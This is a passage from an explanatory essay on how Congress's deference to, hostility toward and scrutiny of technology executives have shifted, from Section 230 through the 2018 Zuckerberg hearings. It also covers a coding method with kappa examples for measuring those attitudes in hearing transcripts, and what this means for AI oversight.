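# Changing attitudes toward technology leaders in Congress, and what they mean for AI oversight

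## How Congress deals with technology companies

In May 2023, senators on a Judiciary subcommittee thanked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for speaking openly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2026, senators on the Banking Committee accused Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, of lying about his company's business in China.

Two hearings about different companies and different questions cannot establish much. They matter for AI policy if they are part of a pattern in which members of Congress trust technology executives in some years, become hostile to them in others, and write worse laws because of these shifts. To judge whether they are, readers need to know what a hearing is for, how a bill becomes law, and who besides Congress makes rules for companies.

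### Committee hearings

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, groups of members from both parties that each cover a field such as banking or the courts. The chair comes from the majority party and sets the agenda. The minority party's leading member is called the ranking member. At hearings, committees question witnesses to gather information.

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of hearing. A legislative hearing informs work on a bill. An oversight hearing, in the strict sense, examines how the executive branch carries out existing policy. An investigative hearing looks into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private companies, and a confirmation hearing examines a president's nominee.

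Committees use these words loosely. The 2023 hearing had "oversight" in its title, but its chair, Richard Blumenthal, introduced it as the first of a series that would help write the rules for AI, which is legislative work. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The 2026 title also mentioned oversight, in that case of export controls. Yet Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, has the chair, Tim Scott, promising to find out "who knew what and when they knew it", which is the language of an investigation. Investigative hearings are by nature more adversarial, so some of the distance between the two occasions comes from the type of hearing and would exist even if senators' view of the industry had never changed. ("Oversight" also has a wider everyday meaning, the supervision of an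 industry by any public body, and "AI oversight" normally carries that one.)

Witnesses usually come by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, then the chair sends a formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses (*Senate Committee Hearings*, 2026). Most people accept, because a hearing lets them put their views before the public. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows that in most House committees the chair can authorize a subpoena alone, though often only after consulting or notifying the ranking member. In the Senate, the chair typically needs the ranking member's agreement, and many committees can also authorize a subpoena by majority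 vote. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to take effect if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Congressional committees can often get technology executives to testify just by threatening to subpoena them. In October 2020 two Senate committees got the heads of large social media and search companies to agree to testify by raising the prospect of subpoenas only days after inviting them, according to Axios' *For tech CEOs, Capitol Hill is now mandatory*. Committees used to negotiate for months over such appearances, and companies typically sent deputies. When Google declined to send its chief executive to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2018, the committee left an empty chair for the company.

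Any senator may administer an oath to a witness. According to the guide to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) papers, most committees rarely require an oath at legislative hearings and use it more at investigative and confirmation hearings. The Judiciary Committee, however, swears in its witnesses by custom, so Altman took the oath at a hearing where people thanked him. An observer can therefore infer little about a committee's mood from the oath alone.

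A hearing opens with statements from the chair and the ranking member, addressed as much to the public as to the witnesses. Witnesses, who have normally submitted written testimony at least a day earlier, then summarize it briefly. Members take turns asking questions, which staff often draft. The turns commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. House rules give each member five minutes per witness in the first round. Some Senate committees set the same limit, while Blumenthal's subcommittee allowed seven minutes. Thirteen senators attended that hearing, so a full first round would have taken about an hour and a half, spread over three witnesses. A senator who spends five of seven minutes on a speech has time for perhaps one question and no follow-up.

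Some questioning continues in writing after a hearing. Four senators sent Altman written questions, including a member of the full committee who had not attended, and the committee published his answers. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, and they usually publish a fuller record later. The record of the Altman hearing came out in 2024 and has more than 1,400 pages, most of them letters and reports from outside groups. News organizations publish transcripts faster but prepare them less carefully. Hendrix's transcript of the Huang hearing appeared the same day, with a warning that it was produced by software and may contain errors.

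A hearing does not commit a committee to any action. In 2006 a House committee questioned internet companies about their work in China, where Google had censored its search results and Yahoo had handed over dissidents' email records. "Your abhorrent activities in China are a disgrace," Representative Tom Lantos told the company representatives. According to Kopytoff (2018), in *What Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Can Learn From Other Tech Leaders*, the issue then died down without new legislation. Both companies did later change their practices in China.

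### How a bill becomes law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The House or Senate then refers it to the committee that covers the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair picks the ones that will get attention. At a meeting called a markup, committee members vote on changes to the text and then on whether to report the bill (send it to the full chamber). Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win that vote.

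In the House, a determined majority can pass bills quickly. The majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. The House takes up most of them under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For more contested bills, the Rules Committee, which largely acts for the majority's leaders, proposes terms of debate, and the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

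In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill, so senators can filibuster by prolonging debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. To overcome a filibuster, at least 16 senators sign a motion for cloture, a formal limit on debate. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and it needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. If it succeeds, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the bill passes or fails by simple majority. Opponents can also filibuster the earlier motion to take up the bill, so its supporters may have to go through the whole procedure twice.

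The Senate usually avoids this by unanimous consent. A senator, usually the majority leader, asks the chamber to take up a bill, often on terms the parties have already negotiated, and if nobody objects it does so at once. A single objection ends the attempt. A senator can also tell the leader privately that they would object (a "hold"), and the leader will then usually not ask. Supporters can still try for cloture, but that takes days of floor time, which leaders ration. For a bill of middling importance, one stubborn senator can therefore be as effective as the 41 needed to block cloture.

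Senators can usually offer amendments unrelated to the bill under debate, so a technology measure that would never get floor time on its own may advance as part of a defense or spending bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

Both chambers must agree to identical text before the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but attempts rarely succeed. A bill expires at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* explains. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters of every unfinished technology bill have about four weeks left before they must start again. Because a bill must pass every stage before the deadline, opponents can defeat it by delaying it. Senator Richard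 Durbin told the 2023 hearing that the Senate's founders wanted it to "slow things down, take a harder look at it".

The Senate's 60-vote threshold is in dispute. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump pressed Senate Republicans in the summer of 2026 to abolish the filibuster for legislation. Democrats won the Senate in November and are now divided over the same question, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Their caucus will hold 56 seats from January. The reform group Expand Democracy calculates in Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that they could change the practice with 51 votes, but at least four of their own members publicly oppose outright abolition. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, so an AI law in 2027 or 2028 will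 realistically need his signature. Unless the Senate changes its practice, it will also need the votes of at least four Republican senators.

### Agencies, presidents, states and courts

Congress often writes a law in general terms and leaves the details to an agency, which issues rules, investigates companies and brings cases against them. Two agencies matter most for technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale and trading of stocks and other investments, which drew it into the argument over cryptocurrency. An agency can act without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

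Both agencies have several commissioners, and such agencies are usually called independent because their members traditionally had some protection from the White House. From 1914, the law allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the court ruled six to three that Trump had lawfully fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent. A president who dislikes how a commissioner treats an industry can now replace that commissioner.

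Presidents also act directly through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies. An order can only use powers over companies that a statute or the Constitution already gives the government, and the next president can revoke it. Joe Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

States can pass their own laws on matters such as consumer protection, privacy and product safety, and their attorneys general can sue companies. State legislatures often act on a new technology before Congress does, partly because they usually need only a simple majority to pass a bill. Courts interpret all these laws and decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers or a law violates the Constitution. They also hear lawsuits from people who say a product harmed them, which can change a company's conduct even when no legislature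 has acted.

Pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same matter, comes up often in disputes over who should regulate technology, and how. Congress can set a federal standard as a minimum, which leaves states free to demand more, or it can forbid states to add anything. Companies generally prefer the second option because one national rule is easier to follow than fifty different ones. But if the national rule turns out to be weak or out of date, states can no longer fill the gap, and Congress has to pass another law to correct it.

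A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Drivers owe one to other people on the road. A law that places this duty on a technology company lets the company choose the steps, and a regulator or court decides, often after someone has been hurt, whether they were reasonable. Altman suggested in a 2023 hearing that the government might instead require licenses and tests before a company develops or releases AI models above some level of capability. Blumenthal, in the same hearing, wanted AI companies to be liable when they cause harm, which is closer to a duty of care. A licensing requirement applies earlier and is more definite, but the people who write it must know in advance what to test for. A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody foresaw in detail when Congress wrote it, but the company learns exactly what it required only when a case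 is decided.

### The argument about changing attitudes

Here, an attitude is the way a legislator or regulator treats a company, its leader or its technology. It is separate from the policy that person supports, since a senator can be courteous to an executive and still vote for a strict law. The case for worrying about changes in attitude has four premises.

1. Attitudes swing. Members of Congress, and some regulators, treat technology executives with deference in some years and with hostility in others.
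2. The swings shape law. They affect which bills move, what those bills contain and how agencies use their powers.
3. Laws that come about in this way are poorly timed. Lawmakers adopt them so early, so late or so fast that the same people, with the knowledge available at a better date, would have written them differently.
4. AI is exposed to the same process.

AI oversight needs institutions whose knowledge, powers and effort do not depend on how lawmakers currently feel about the industry and that can still change their rules when the evidence changes.

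Parts of this argument are years old. Kopytoff wrote in 2018 that technology executives got a "usually friendly reception" in Washington, interrupted by the occasional scandal, after which political attention "invariably turns elsewhere". Blumenthal raised the worry about timing at the Altman hearing, saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. He was complaining about Congress acting too late. The argument also covers laws passed too early or in a rush, and under this argument both errors have the same cause.

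## Deference, hostility and scrutiny, and how to read them in a hearing transcript

To find out whether attitudes in Congress swing, readers need a way to identify those attitudes in a transcript that a second reader could repeat. Everyday descriptions such as "friendly" or "a grilling" are too loose because they mix up how politely members speak to a witness with how hard they check what the witness tells them.

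Deference means accepting an executive's account, expertise or proposals without testing them. Hostility means treating an executive as a culprit regardless of their answers. Scrutiny means testing an executive's claims against evidence, whether politely or harshly.

Deference is easy to overlook because a deferential exchange often sounds like ordinary conversation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. At the first, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, and added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". In Leach's reading, senators adopted the industry's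 claims and dropped the qualifications. Leach is a firm critic of the industry, and relies on chosen passages without counting how often senators kept a qualification. Blumenthal may simply have been listing hopes, but nobody asked which of the uses existed.

Hostility is easier to spot. At a January 2024 hearing on children's online safety, Senator Lindsey Graham told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had "blood on [his] hands". Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) recount the episode in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*. Grandstanding here means using question time to send a message to an audience instead of to get information. It is often hostile, but a speech praising a company is grandstanding too.

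It also matters whether a member's attitude is toward the person, the company or the technology. Senator Cory Booker told the 2023 hearing that this was "the best time to be alive because of technology, innovation, and everything". That is praise for technology in general and doesn't show what he thought of OpenAI. At the March 2023 House hearing with TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, the target was the company. *When Science Communication Meets Politics* (Liu and Li, 2026) used software to sort members' questions into topics, and nearly half the weight fell on the Chinese Communist Party and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. An American company with the same app would presumably not have faced those questions. Attitudes toward the technology and the person can even conflict. A senator who thinks Nvidia's chips are decisive for national power has more reason to be angry with Huang about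 selling them to China.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Senators can scrutinize a witness courteously, so politeness in a transcript doesn't prove deference. In an invented example, a chief executive testifies that the company never sells its customers' locations, and a senator replies, "Thank you, that's reassuring. Could you help me with page 12 of this contract, which sets a price for them?" The senator is polite but is scrutinizing the claim by raising a document that contradicts it.

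Real exchanges are rarely so easy to classify. A member civilly asked Chew whether anyone affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party had discussed the hearing with him or others in TikTok's senior management. Chew answered that he had not had any discussions with Chinese government officials since becoming chief executive. His answer left out the other senior managers and anyone affiliated with the party who was not a government official. The exchange is scrutiny if the member notices this and asks again, but it is closer to deference if the member thanks him and moves on, even though the question was good.

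Graham's remark contains no question, so it tests nothing. But a question may also test nothing. In October 2020 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "Is Blake Lemoine, one of your engineers, still working with you?" Pichai did not know. Blackburn explained that Lemoine "has had very unkind things to say about me", according to Reason (2020). She was asking for information, but it had no bearing on anything Pichai had claimed. Of the three definitions, her question best fits hostility, directed at the company, because it implies that Google was wrong to keep a critic on its staff.

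Senators can praise a founder and still call for strict law, as they did at the Altman hearing. Their attitudes are harder to read when the founder proposed the strict law, as Altman did with licensing. A senator who supports licensing because Altman recommends it, without asking which competitors a license would keep out, is deferring to him even though the rule is tough. A senator who thanks Altman and then asks that question is scrutinizing him. A bill alone therefore doesn't show its supporters' attitudes toward the founder.

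### Why counting words misleads

The easiest way to measure the tone of a hearing is to count words in the transcript. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, did this for the five and a half hours of testimony at the July 2020 House antitrust hearing with the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It counted "good" 31 times (first misprinted as 21) and "harm" 29 times. With six uses each of "abuse" and "bad", the negative words totaled 41, so MediaPost judged the hearing more negative than positive.

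A ratio of 41 to 31 suggests a mildly critical hearing, but the news report on ClickOrlando's *James Sensenbrenner* page describes "hostile questioning and frequent interruptions" from members of both parties. The two accounts differ because word counts are poor evidence of how one person treats another. A count of "good" includes "good morning" and "good faith". A count of the whole transcript also includes the witnesses' words, so an executive who denies doing harm adds one to the count for "harm". Interruptions aren't counted, and Blackburn's question about the engineer contains no negative word.

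Word counts show what a hearing was about better than they show attitudes toward the executives. "Competition" came up 118 times and "data" 96 times, and members and witnesses mentioned Zuckerberg 67 times and Pichai 24 times. Those figures measure attention, which an executive can attract by being admired, by being feared or by talking a lot.

### A method for coding a hearing

Researchers measuring attitudes have to judge whole exchanges, and they need rules to keep their expectations from biasing those judgments. One workable procedure has five steps.

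1. Choose the hearings by a fixed rule. For example, take every public House or Senate hearing since 1997 at which the founder or chief executive of a technology company testified, and settle the list of companies before anyone opens a transcript. Without a rule, researchers pick the hearings they remember, and people tend to remember the heated ones.

2. Split each transcript into question turns. A turn is one question together with the remarks leading up to it, the answer, and the member's reaction to the answer. The reaction has to be there because hostility means carrying on regardless of what the witness replies. A speech without a question counts as a turn of its own. Then remove the speakers' names and parties.

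3. Score each turn separately for respect and for testing. Respect gets −1 if the member insults the witness or presumes guilt, 0 if the tone is neutral, and +1 if the member praises the witness or takes the witness's word. A routine "thank you for being here" scores 0, since nearly everyone says it. Testing gets 0 if the member checks no claim, 1 if the member asks for a relevant fact but does nothing with the answer, and 2 if the member sets the answer against evidence or pursues an evasion. Coders also note whether the object is the person, the company or the technology.

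4. Have two people code the same turns without consulting each other, and calculate how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. If agreement is poor, rewrite the instructions and try again on fresh turns.

5. Combine the scores only at the end. A 2 for testing means scrutiny, whatever the respect score. A 0 for testing means deference if respect is +1 and hostility if it is −1. The remaining turns are mostly ordinary requests for information, and should stay unlabeled.

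Removing the names matters because a human coder who sees a famous senator's name will score partly from memory. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) trained software to predict a questioner's party from the words of the question, and its accuracy rose from 59 percent without names to 92 percent with them.

Applied to the exchanges above, the scores come out as follows.

| Turn | Respect | Testing | Object | Label |
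|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented question about the location contract | 0 or +1 | 2 | company | scrutiny |
| Question to Chew about the Communist Party, if the member moves on | 0 | 1 | company | none |
| Graham to Zuckerberg | −1 | 0 | person | hostility |
| Blackburn to Pichai | −1 | 0 | company | hostility |
| Booker on the best time to be alive | +1 | 0 | technology | deference |

Coders could reasonably dispute several entries. Graham's accusation may be aimed at Meta as much as at Zuckerberg, and Blackburn's tone might look neutral to someone who missed the grievance behind her words. Step 4 is meant to show how common such disputes are.

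The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In an invented example, coders A and B each read 100 turns and decide only whether the member tests a claim.

| | B: tests | B: does not test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests | 20 | 10 | 30 |
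| A: does not test | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 turns, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder answers "tests" for 30 percent of turns. If they had assigned answers at random at the same rates, both would have chosen "tests" in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of cases and "does not test" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Researchers commonly call that moderate agreement, and many would want a higher kappa before drawing conclusions from the codes.

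The correction for chance matters most when the thing being coded is rare. Suppose two coders each find 6 insulting turns in 100, but only 2 of them are the same turns. They agree on 92 turns (2 insulting, 90 not), but chance alone would produce agreement on about 89 (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.89), so kappa is only about 0.29. The coders agree that most of the hearing was civil but mostly disagree about which turns were insulting, which is what the researchers want to know. For the three-point scales, a weighted kappa is better because it treats a gap between −1 and +1 as worse than a gap between 0 and +1.

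A language model could serve as one of the coders and score far more hearings than people can read. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five openly available models score political texts from 1 to 9, including 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. The models bunched their scores on a few numbers and agreed with one another moderately at best. Asking which of two texts showed more of a quality worked better than asking for a score directly, and smaller models trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons matched or beat larger ones without that training. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The same test can be used to check whether a current model is good enough, by calculating its kappa with human coders on a sample.

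### What researchers have measured

No study has measured how members of Congress have treated technology executives over decades. Claims that Congress has turned against the industry, or warmed to it again, rest on readings of selected hearings. The material for such a study exists, though, and researchers have developed many of the techniques.

The largest collection is *CoCoHD*, the Congress Committee Hearing Dataset (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 32,697 hearings by 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024 and includes transcripts for 32,435 of them. Hiray and colleagues took 1,586 transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee and labeled 1,000 sentences as favoring more fossil fuel, favoring less, neutral or irrelevant. Two people labeled each sentence independently, and a third settled their disagreements. A language model trained on these labels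 then scored the committee's other hearings. A similar method could work for technology companies, but the labels would have to record how the speaker treated the witness instead of which policy the sentence favored.

C-QUERI, the dataset behind the test with and without names, comes closer to the right unit. Rudra and colleagues broke 16,130 hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress (2003 to early 2022) into 3.3 million utterances and paired members' questions with the answers. When they checked 800 utterances by hand, the software had told questions from answers correctly 87 percent of the time. Party showed only faintly in the questions alone. Without names, software predicting a member's party did only about eight points better than always guessing the more common party. The results for single committees need the same comparison. The software was right 72 percent of the time for the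 House oversight committee, where guessing "Republican" every time would have scored 70. It beat the simple guess by about ten points for House Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology business, but by less than one point for the Senate's commerce committee. Party is also different from attitude, since two Republicans can question the same executive in opposite ways.

The most developed measure of members' conduct concerns grandstanding. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park analyzed 1,026,677 statements by committee members in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park had 169 online workers, who had passed a qualifying test, compare short passages in pairs and choose which was more opinionated or grandstanding and which more factual or information-seeking. Their comparisons produced scores for 3,000 passages. Park then trained statistical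 models to predict the scores from the wording and applied them to the whole collection. On 300 passages held back from training, the predictions correlated with the workers' scores at 0.70, which is good enough for averages over many statements but weak for judging any single one. The scores are relative, so they can be used to compare how much members grandstand but not to estimate what share of all statements is grandstanding.

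Park's measure would not capture a shift from deference to hostility. Workers were told to count a statement as grandstanding if it "denounces or praises a person or an institution", so praising a founder and attacking one both raise the score.

Members of the minority party grandstand more, and the same person does so more in the minority than in the majority. The difference was about 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 when one party held both Congress and the presidency, on a scale where members' scores typically vary by about 4.3. House Democrats grandstanded more than Republicans in the eight Congresses in which Democrats were the minority, and Republicans grandstanded more in the two in which Republicans were the minority. A researcher who followed one party across a change of control could therefore mistake the effect of moving into the minority for a change in the party's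 attitude toward an industry.

Scores also depend on the purpose of the hearing. Using Park's approach on a sample of hearings, Lewallen and colleagues found that hearings on a problem scored about 0.65 points higher than hearings on a proposed solution and 1.4 points higher than hearings on how an existing policy was working. Committees often hold hearings on a problem first and on a bill later, so an industry could appear to regain Congress's favor when the committee has only moved to the next stage of its work. Lewallen and colleagues also found that science and technology hearings had the lowest average scores of any subject. Their data end in 2016, before Zuckerberg first testified to Congress in 2018, so they cover a calmer period and cannot show when it ended.

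In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You have since rated members' questioning separately for grandstanding and analytical engagement, much as step 3 does, using transcripts from 1997 to 2018. They found that members of both parties grandstand more when questioning witnesses from universities and think tanks, and that Republicans engage less analytically, especially with university scholars. Nobody has yet published an equivalent study of company executives.

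Work on technology hearings mostly covers single events or single years. Liu and Li analyzed the question period of the 2023 TikTok hearing, where members spoke 73 percent of the 51,745 words and word-like units. Republicans favored terms such as "Communist", "Party" and "code", and Democrats favored "misinformation", "law" and "people". Liu and Li then coded Chew's replies by the tactic he used to avoid blame. He changed the subject in about 30 percent of cases, claimed not to know in 18 percent, and denied the act in another 18 percent. They argue that these choices explain why American media found him uncooperative. However, some of the replies they print as examples of changing the subject break off in mid-sentence, so some of what they coded as evasion may be members cutting him off. Coding only one side of an exchange makes such cases hard to judge. *'Here in the US'* also covers only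 one side. It examines the opening statements of the four chief executives at the 2020 antitrust hearing, which are good evidence of what the companies wanted Congress to believe.

Chamber of Progress, an industry group, analyzed testimony from 28 hearings for *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), using a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor. The group concluded that over the year Congress moved from talk of a new federal agency toward rules for specific harms in specific sectors. It presented this shift as Congress becoming better informed, but it has technology companies as partners, so that interpretation deserves more caution than the topic counts. Neither measures how members treated witnesses.

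Two long-run studies partly make up for the lack of one on deference and hostility toward technology leaders in Congress. Fritzen (2021), in *The Images of Giant Corporations in 21st-Century American Politics*, coded floor speeches and hearings from 2000 to 2020 for hostility to big corporations. The study covers Congress and most of the relevant years, but it includes banks, drug makers and oil companies along with technology firms, and it doesn't also measure deference. Clayman, Elliott and colleagues (2006), in *Historical Trends in Questioning Presidents, 1953-2000*, studied how journalists questioned presidents at news conferences. They scored ten features of each question's design, grouped under initiative, directness, assertiveness and adversarialness, and found a long-term decline in deference. Their work shows that researchers can trace deference across half a century of transcripts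 if they score the same features throughout.

It would help to score hostility and scrutiny separately, because they can move in different directions. The main lesson of the first big technology hearings after the 2016 election was how little members understood about the companies. In Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished* (2021), Matt Perault of Duke University said that lawmakers had come a long way in grasping the companies' business models. The antitrust hearing with the "hostile questioning" took place between those first hearings and 2021. A single scale from friendly to unfriendly would show the worsening tone but miss the improved understanding.

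### What never reaches the transcript

A transcript covers only the witnesses who attended. Google's chair was empty at a 2018 hearing, and Altman declined an invitation in September 2026, so neither case left an exchange to code. Hearings will look friendlier than Congress is if executives stay away when they expect a rough reception, and more hostile than it is if they come only under threat of a subpoena.

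Committees also choose their witnesses. As Ban, Park and You (2025) point out in *How Congress Gathers Information*, members of Congress decide on subjects from health care to national security without being experts in them, so they depend on outsiders. An earlier article by the same three researchers, *How Are Politicians Informed*, examines who those outsiders are, using data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies*, summarizes its finding that several factors matter and partisan incentives matter most. The witness list can therefore express an attitude before anyone speaks. At the first three of the AI hearings that Leach studied, five of the nine witnesses held senior posts at OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the other four were academics, so senators who treated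 all nine with equal respect would still have heard mostly from the industry.

Some hearings are missing from the record simply because committees do not have to print a transcript. When Hiray and colleagues collected their data, they found no transcripts for 2021 or 2022 from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had prioritized video during the pandemic. The committee questioned Chew in 2023, so a study of attitudes toward social media companies would have a two-year gap just before that hearing.

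Hearing transcripts don't record private contact. A senator may denounce a chief executive on camera and take the same person's advice on the wording of a bill the following week. The problem also applies outside Congress. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committee reports, acknowledges that official documents are a proxy for what policymakers think, and that their personal views remain unknown without interviews.

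Members' behavior on camera is partly a performance, and voters appear to reward it. Park (2023) tested this in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, using House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) reported from a draft of the research that members' vote share tends to rise when they grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress. Few voters watch hearings, but members share their best moments in newsletters, press releases and social media posts. News coverage adds to the incentive. Most reports of the January 2024 hearing focused on lines like Graham's, and Lewallen and colleagues argue that members would grandstand less if substantive questions got more coverage.

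This section counts a performed attitude as an attitude, whatever the member privately feels, because the performance affects the witness, the viewers and perhaps the next bill. But anger in a transcript is weak evidence that a member will vote for a strict law, and finding that out requires looking at the member's votes.

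## Social media: from protection to accusation

In 1996 Congress gave online companies a legal protection that few other businesses have, and that protection is still in force. But at a hearing in January 2024, a senator pressed Mark Zuckerberg into standing up and apologizing to parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths or abuse.

### Protection, 1996 to 2016

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The judge reasoned that Prodigy acted as a publisher, like a newspaper, because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, a federal court had cleared a rival, CompuServe, because it did not review what appeared on its service. A company that removed abusive posts therefore ran more legal risk than one that removed nothing.

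Two House members, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote an amendment to reverse this. The House adopted it by 420 to 4, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. One part bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. If a user posts a false accusation about a restaurant, the owner can sue the user but not the site. The other part protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply, and companies remain responsible for anything they write themselves.

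Cox and Wyden wanted companies to moderate without fear of lawsuits and the industry to grow. In the statute's findings, Congress wrote that the internet had "flourished, to the benefit of all Americans, with a minimum of government regulation". Congress was deferring to a technology rather than to leaders such as Zuckerberg, who was 11 at the time.

However, the same statute made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, a provision the Senate had backed by 84 to 16. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in 1997 and left Section 230 standing. Later that year a federal appeals court extended Section 230's protection to a company that had ignored a victim's complaints about a post. The industry thus owed its favorable position partly to judges, and Congress was less deferential in the 1990s than that position suggests.

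The heads of social media companies did not testify in the following two decades, so the best example of the mood in Congress is a hearing about Apple. In May 2013 a Senate subcommittee examined how the company avoided US taxes, and its chair, Carl Levin, accused Apple of seeking "the Holy Grail of tax avoidance". Senator Rand Paul said he was offended by the hearing's tone and that Congress should apologize to Apple. Senator John McCain, who had helped lead the inquiry, asked chief executive Tim Cook why he had to keep updating the apps on his iPhone. Regulators were somewhat tougher. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy and secured an order that later exposed the company to a $5 billion penalty.

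### The turn, 2016 to 2018

Republicans complained first. In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported claims by former contractors that Facebook kept conservative stories out of its trending topics list. John Thune, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg asking for an explanation. Facebook denied any systematic bias.

The Democrats' complaint followed Donald Trump's election that November. Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories on Facebook had influenced the result. A year later Facebook estimated that posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company running fake American accounts, might have reached 126 million people. The companies sent lawyers to hearings in the fall of 2017, where Senator Al Franken asked how Facebook had missed election ads "paid for in rubles", and Senator Dianne Feinstein told the companies to deal with the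 problem "or we will".

Zuckerberg had to appear before Congress himself after newspapers reported in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz. Facebook at that time let the quiz's maker collect data about their friends too, and the maker passed it to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

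On April 10, 2018, Zuckerberg testified for nearly five hours before a joint session of two Senate committees. Thune asked how his apology differed from more than a decade of earlier promises. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain "a business model in which users don't pay for your service". "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied, and Hatch said, "I see. That's great." The clip became a common example of Congress's ignorance. That was a little unfair, since Hatch led the Senate Republicans' technology task force and may well have known the answer.

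Other members questioned Zuckerberg more effectively. Senator Richard Durbin asked whether he would tell the room which hotel he had slept in. When Zuckerberg declined, Durbin said that this might be what the hearing was about. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly, and Zuckerberg replied, "It certainly doesn't feel like that to me." Senator Ted Cruz raised a different concern, that Facebook engaged in "a pervasive pattern of bias and political censorship". In the House the next day, Representative Anna Eshoo asked Zuckerberg whether his own data was among the data sold, and he said yes.

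Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent on the day of the Senate hearing, their best day in almost two years. Many commentators concluded that investors saw no threat from Congress. The Nasdaq rose about 2 percent that day, so only around half of the gain was specific to Facebook, but investors plainly did not expect a costly law. Congress passed no general privacy law in response to the scandal. On the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony, Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, which withdrew Section 230's protection in some sex-trafficking cases, but that bill dated from 2017. When Facebook forecast slower growth in July 2018, its shares fell 19 percent in a day.

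### Opposite complaints, 2018 to 2021

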